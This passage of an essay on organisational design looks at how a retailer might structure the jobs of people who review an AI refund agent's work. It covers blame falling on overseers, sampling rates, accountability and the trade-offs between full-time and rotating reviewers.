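Poor job design can also be unfair. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone*, which Passi and Singh apply to the overseers of agents. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of her cases is the accident at Three Mile Island. A light in the control room led the operators to believe that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Investigators put much of the blame on the operators. A refund reviewer who trusts the label "resolved" could be misled and blamed in the same way if the label means only that the agent has stopped working on the case.

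Cherns's principle that authority should match responsibility applies here. Gudela Grote, Sharon Parker and Kevin Crowston similarly argue that organizations should align accountability with control, both among the people who develop an AI system and among those who use it.

Suppose 5 percent of the refunds that the agent pays without asking are wrong, which is 5 an hour in each region. The reviewer has time to check 2 refunds out of 100, so in ten hours he or she will see an average of one wrong refund while the agent pays 50. A reviewer whose job description includes "responsible for the accuracy of refunds" is then accountable for 49 errors he or she never saw.

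The retailer could correct this by giving the reviewer more control, such as more time or the power to hold a type of refund until someone has investigated. It could also make the reviewer answerable only for the cases he or she decides or checks. Whoever chose to check only 2 percent would then answer for the errors the sample misses, and the platform team would answer for a payment tool that accepts any account.

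Narrower accountability lets people blame each other when an error falls between their jobs. The retailer could reduce this risk by naming a person responsible for each row of its variance table. It should also judge reviewers partly on how they reached a decision. A reviewer who checked the delivery scans but was fooled by a good forgery has done the job properly, unlike one who approved a correct refund without reading the case.

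### Full-time reviewers or part of a wider job

The tutors oversaw their assistant as part of a wider job, as the developers did their agents. A retailer could instead employ people at head office who review the refund agent's work all day. None of these studies compared the two arrangements directly, but together they suggest what each would do well:

| | Full-time reviewer at head office | Regional clerk with other duties |
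|---|---|---|
| Skill | Sees many of the agent's errors, but may never decide a refund without it | Keeps dealing with customers, but sees fewer of the agent's errors |
| Monotony | Reviews similar cases all day | Has more variety, but may neglect reviewing when busy |
| Feedback | Usually has to wait for a report | Hears from customers and couriers |
| Independence | Has no stake in the region's targets, but may learn to see cases as the agent presents them | Has other knowledge to test the agent against, but shares the team's targets |

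A full-time reviewer who decides 10 cases an hour, or 80 a day, will recognize the agent's habits sooner than a clerk who reviews a few between other tasks. That advantage shrinks if the reviewer knows refunds only from the agent's summaries. Someone who has never handled a returned television may not realize that a photograph of the damage shows the wrong model.

Full-time oversight also makes monotony harder to escape. The tutors could tolerate a repetitive task partly because it took up little of their week. Faas and colleagues suggest that contact with other people matters more when oversight is somebody's main task, because no other part of the job provides it. But in a wider job, helping the customer on the phone will nearly always feel more urgent than checking yesterday's refunds. The clerk's manager would have to protect time for reviewing, for example by taking the clerk off the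 phones from two until three.

Mitchell and her co-authors recommend separating the roles so that nobody who benefits from an approval gives it, which favors putting oversight in head office. But an overseer also needs to form a judgment independently of the agent, and a clerk who still works with customers may be better at that than someone at head office who sees only what the agent has written.

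Rotation could preserve some of a reviewer's independence and working knowledge. Mitchell and her co-authors suggest moving people between tasks, or between versions of a task with and without AI. A northern clerk could spend one month in four reviewing the southern region's refunds, then go back to serving customers. During that month, the clerk would have no stake in the south's targets but would still know what a doctored receipt looks like. But the clerk would be slower with southern couriers. The northern team would also be one person short, so its manager may be tempted to send the clerk it will miss least.
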